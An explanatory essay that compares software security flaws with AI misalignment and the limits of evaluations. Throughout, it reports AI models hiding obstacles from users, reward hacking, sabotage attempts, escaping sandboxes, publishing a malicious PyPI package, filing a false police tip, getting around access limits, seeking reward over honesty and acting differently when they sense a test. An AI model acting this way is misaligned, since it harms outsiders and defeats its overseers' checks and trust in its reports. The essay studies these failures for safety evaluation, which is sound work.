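Users are less likely to notice something that a model leaves out. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

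Suppose a manager asks a model to add up the salaries in three payroll files, one of which is missing. The model adds up the other two and returns a total without mentioning the missing file. The manager sees a finished report and has no reason to complain.

A model that doesn't disclose missing files can still pass an evaluation in two cases. If all three files are present, it has nothing to disclose. If one is missing, the report passes when the evaluator checks only its layout and addition. To find the omission, the evaluator has to remove a file and then check whether the model disclosed that the file was missing.

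OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, much as reminders about security reduced insecure code in BaxBench.

### Situations that no evaluation had posed

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at a task. They trained a model on programming tasks that allowed cheating, and it learned to cheat. It also started to misbehave in ways the training had not directly rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. The researchers then gave it standard safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards it looked aligned in chat-like evaluations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools such as a file system.

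An evaluator who used only chats would have concluded that the safety training had worked. That conclusion would have been correct for chats, just as a program without certificate checks does connect to the right server.

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four real incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

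In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. In all four cases, the models were still trying to solve the exercise, so an oracle that checked only whether they were working on the assigned problem would have found nothing wrong.

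Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. After the incidents, it built simulated versions of such exercises. It also built tasks in programming and related fields that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The table gives the share of runs in which each of five models misbehaved.

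| Model | Severely harmful action in a cybersecurity exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Claude Mythos 5's behaviour was easy to produce once somebody had set up the right situation, just as a missing certificate check is easy to expose with a false certificate. The two columns also show that a model's behaviour in one situation can reveal little about its behaviour in another. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the cybersecurity runs.

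These percentages don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because another AI system set up the cybersecurity exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic therefore can't be sure how far the results apply to real systems.

Another scenario recreated parts of an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs. This variant had appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader to satisfy and no reward for misbehaving.

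### Choosing the more usable model

Anthropic's account also describes a choice between two versions of Claude Mythos 5. The first was trained on some tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalized for asking the user unnecessary questions.

The second version did slightly worse in alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic had weak evidence that the impossible tasks made the model lazier, so it released the second version.

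It now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training from an earlier stage of the same model with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Some app developers whom Fahl and colleagues interviewed made a similar choice when they removed a certificate check for their customers' convenience. A model that stops at a limit is also less convenient than one that keeps going, and employees using it for everyday work may never reach a situation in which stopping matters. Unlike those developers, Anthropic had alignment evaluations to consult, but the evaluations were not sensitive enough to settle the choice.

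### Honesty that depends on the grader

Some behaviour looks right in every run, and only a comparison shows what it depends on. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model that keeps its promises in every test may be doing what its developers want, or it may be doing what it predicts the grader will reward. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

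Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, measured it by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
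2. They generated a matching set with the two preferences reversed.
3. They trained one copy of the model on the first set and another copy on the second. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. Write *R*(task) for the share of runs in which a copy breaks its promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and *R*(honesty) for the share after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The measure of reward-seeking is

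*R*(task) − *R*(honesty).

A model that ignores the grader and follows the leadership would get a negative score, because in each fictional world the leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues applied the test to two unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They ran each version about 300 times.

| Version | *R*(task) | *R*(honesty) | Difference |
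|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An evaluator who had only the copy of the late version that broke its promise in 9% of runs would see a model that usually kept its word. The other copy shows that this honesty depended heavily on what the model believed the grader wanted. A static IV is similarly hard to detect because each ciphertext could also have come from a correct program.

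The documents need to give the two parties opposing preferences so that a model can't please both. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about one party at a time, and the results were misleading. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain style of code. The model adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership must support the law.

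The researchers also tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time. It also distinguished an ordinary model from one that another group had trained to reward hack. When the models made a harmless choice between two styles of code, the gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 for the one trained to reward hack.

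The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The late version broke its promise in nearly 87% of runs before it had read any of the documents, so a plain test of promise-keeping would have caught the problem. The comparison helped to explain the problem, but it would matter more for a model that behaves well in the plain test. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, warns that a reward-seeker may score highly on alignment evaluations, in which case a good score wouldn't distinguish it from an aligned model.

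This comparison takes far more work than the one-line test for a static IV. Each copy had to train on about 9,200 documents, so only someone who can train the model can run the comparison.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Access also made a difference in a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. A reward model is an AI system that scores another model's answers during training. The trained model had learned of supposed errors in these scores, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and it acted on them even when this made its answers worse.

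Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. Only one team had such limited access, so the experiment can't show that outside testing always fails. The teams also differed in their members and methods.

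Anthropic later replicated the model to develop new auditing methods. Attempts to expose the replica's objective through conversation alone also failed, which adds some support to the fourth team's result. The ROCA flaw in Infineon's chips was similarly hard to detect from outside until researchers knew what pattern to look for.

Audits do better when a model does not try to hide what it is doing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses to audit models before release. They prepared three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

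## Where does the comparison between software flaws and AI misalignment fail?

A misused cipher does no harm until an attacker exploits it. It violates a written definition, behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and comes from code that people can read. None of this is entirely true of a misaligned AI model. Some of these differences make misalignment easier to find than a static IV, and others make it harder.

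### Harm without an attacker

A payroll program with a static IV can run for years without harming anyone, as long as nobody copies its database. A misaligned model can do damage without an attacker, so one might expect the damage to reveal the fault.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. The report, published on October 9, describes four things that Claude models did during evaluations and internal use without Anthropic intending them:

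- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- getting around a token or a fee that restricted access to data;
- using URL shorteners to get past limits in the tool that fetched web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity exercises.

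On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. The page contained no description, but the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named there (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

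The tip entered police records, but the email announcing it went to spam. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until September 28, 72 days later, when Anthropic found it in its test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

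In one respect, the false tip was easier to recognise than a static IV. A single ciphertext with a static IV looks fine, but anyone who compared the tip with the web page could see that it was wrong, though someone still had to check. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Anthropic found most of the October cases. In July, the company began reviewing transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did in each run. It started with cybersecurity evaluations in which internet access should have been off, then added tests in which access was deliberately on. It first looked for incidents as serious as the earlier break-ins, found none, and then searched for milder ones.

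Searching transcripts for incidents takes a lot of work. In its September assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic said that its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of runs that included a fourth incident. The next scan covered about 481 million transcripts. Its first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Rijo notes that the October report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so readers can't tell from it how often models behave this way.

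A fault that needs no attacker to trigger it shows up more often as people use the system more. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 100,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while customers who run a million tasks a day will encounter it about ten times daily. Use can therefore reveal faults that testing missed, but only after release, and only if somebody recognises the results as harmful.

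### No agreed definition to test against

Cryptographers have an agreed and precise definition of secure encryption, the IND-CPA game, and public catalogues list the known misuses. So a tester can write a negative test for a static IV without knowing what the program is for. But alignment researchers have no agreed definition of aligned behaviour from which to write such a test.

Anthropic's instructions for the Philadelphia run banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. A negative test based on this list would have checked for logins and purchases, but the false tip might have passed, depending on whether the evaluator counted it as destructive. Few people would defend the tip after reading it, but an evaluator has to think of it in advance to test for it.

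Evaluators can, however, test for particular failures without defining alignment as a whole. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human who was acting for them. The studies are meant to give developers concrete failures to measure and guard against. In earlier scenarios, models resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios. Wycheproof's collection of bad cryptographic inputs similarly grew from known attacks.

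Cryptography is also an unusually tidy part of computer security. John Maxwell, a programmer who commented on MIRI's first security dialogue after taking a computer security course, found cryptography fairly coherent but called the field as a whole "a hodgepodge of unrelated topics". Testers in the rest of computer security also rely heavily on lists of past failures, so alignment testing looks less backward compared with their work than with cryptography.

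Assuming that AES itself is sound, cryptographers can prove that CBC mode with random IVs meets the IND-CPA definition. Nobody can give a comparable proof for an AI model without first settling what the proof should show, and a longer list of failures won't provide that proof.

### Models that recognise a test

A program with a static IV uses the same IV whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model can detect signs of a test and change its behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

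A model that behaves well because it suspects a test looks safer than it is, and one that attacks a target because it thinks the target is fake may look more dangerous than it is. Neither problem arises when a tester encrypts a message twice and compares the IVs.

A model can learn to tell tests from real use without its developers intending it, and they may not know which clues it relies on. Ordinary software can also recognise a test if its makers design it to. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software for its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running.

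Records of real use can avoid the problem because they show how a model behaves outside tests. According to Rijo, Anthropic is now scanning its internal use of Claude as well as its evaluations. But such a scan can find harmful actions only after they have happened, so it can't replace testing before release.

### Readable code and partly understood weights

An auditor can point to the line of code that contains a hardcoded key. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts, and no single number corresponds to "submit false tips". Interpretability researchers try to work out what the calculations inside a model represent.

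Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5's internal activity to assess the model's claim, during the PyPI incident, that it was in a simulation. This helped only modestly. Anthropic found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified.

Experiments on the model's behaviour were more informative. The researchers restarted the model at different points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Both experiments compare runs, as the test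 for a static IV does.

Models also write out reasoning in ordinary language, which ciphers don't. This makes some faults easier to find, but the reasoning can mislead. Anthropic at first concluded, largely from what the models wrote, that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later said that it should not have made such a strong claim on that basis. When Anthropic tried an automated monitor for sabotage and recklessness on the three main incidents, the monitor caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A different set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

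Having the code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the fault, so the contrast with software is smaller than it first seems. The weakness in Debian's random number generator went undiscovered for about two years, although the code was public. Conversely, in the 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective, all three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective.

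Software flaws and AI misalignment differ more in how they are repaired. A programmer can replace a static IV with a random one, run the test again and know why the result changed. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause to correct, though it could reduce the behaviour by adding more alignment exercises to training.

### The objection from trained systems

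Some researchers think these differences make security a poor guide to AI. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 essay replying to Yudkowsky that intuitions from computer security poorly predict which alignment problems will be hard.

The comparison fails partly because software is more brittle than a neural network. Changing one letter in a program's source code will often stop the program from running, but a neural network usually still works after developers double its size or remove some of its weights at random. Someone used to software might therefore expect small errors in training to be disastrous when they are not.

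The comparison also fails because security engineers assume an intelligent opponent is looking for the one weakness they overlooked, while a team training a model normally has no such opponent. If training goes well, the model won't become one.

Critics also say the two fields have different standards of evidence. In security, a researcher earns credit for an attack by showing that it works. In 2023, critics could say that hardly anyone had demonstrated the predicted alignment failures, except in toy systems. They suspected that people noticed and shared the few alarming results more than the reassuring ones.

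The argument about rigidity is weaker than it looks, because software can contain serious mistakes and still work normally, as all four misuses show. A neural network's tolerance of errors leaves even more room for faults that don't affect performance. Tolerating random damage also doesn't protect a system against deliberately chosen inputs. Researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs with simple strategies that exploit gaps in their play. Pope's defenders reply that this isn't misalignment, since the program was still trying to win. That is fair, but it doesn't show that tolerating errors makes a system safe.

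Yudkowsky answers the argument about adversaries by pointing out that optimization can expose weaknesses without an attacker. The experiments on reward hacking support him, because training led models to cheat without anyone trying to break them. Schneier, who popularised the term "security mindset", also used it for the general habit of asking how a thing could be made to fail, not just for defending software. One of his examples was a company that sold ant farms by mail.

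Researchers can now point to real incidents as well as toy demonstrations, but Anthropic found no sign that the models in the four break-ins had worked together, pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The break-ins are good evidence that capable models can be reckless in situations nobody tested, but much weaker evidence that models secretly work against their developers. Pope's objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that every prediction from computer security applies to AI, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that a performance test can miss a fault that leaves performance unchanged.

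### Missing basic precautions

Maxwell made a more practical criticism of MIRI's dialogue. Yudkowsky had contrasted the security mindset with "ordinary paranoia", or defending against attacks one can easily imagine, which he considered insufficient. Maxwell replied that software has so many vulnerabilities because most organisations lack even ordinary paranoia.

Maxwell gave two examples from companies where he had worked. One hired expensive consultants after a major data breach but never took a basic step that would have prevented the same vulnerability from returning. At the other, an engineer used the standard print function on a web page instead of the safe version, and attackers exploited the mistake, which a simple search of the code would have found. Maxwell blamed incentives, since people don't get promoted for preventing attacks. Two companies are weak evidence about a whole industry,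 but many cases of misused cryptography fit the pattern, such as developers forgetting to turn a certificate check back on.

The 2026 AI incidents partly fit it too. Anthropic believes the four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, as the company had intended. Checking that a machine has no internet connection requires no theory of alignment. But this precaution would only have contained a model that was still disposed to attack systems outside its task, and Anthropic says Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail.

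### Functional evaluations and alignment evaluations

In many cases, the evidence supports the claim that functional evaluations miss misalignment. People who draw the comparison sometimes conclude from this that all evaluations miss it, which doesn't follow. Similarly, when code with a static IV passes a round-trip test, that doesn't show that every test would miss the flaw.

Developers now test for misalignment directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. Outside testers find faults too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected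 real people and organizations. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem about 79% of the time, but ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of showing it.

Alignment evaluations can still miss serious faults, as Anthropic's did before the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic considers it an open research problem to build evaluations that represent how a model will behave in real use.

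Realistic tests of AI models can also harm outsiders, which tests of encryption don't. Encrypting the same message twice hurts nobody, whereas the AISI exercise exposed the model's behaviour by letting it affect outsiders. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic has switched off live access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works reliably. Both changes protect the public but remove the conditions in which these faults appeared, so evaluators now need simulations realistic enough for the faults to appear again.
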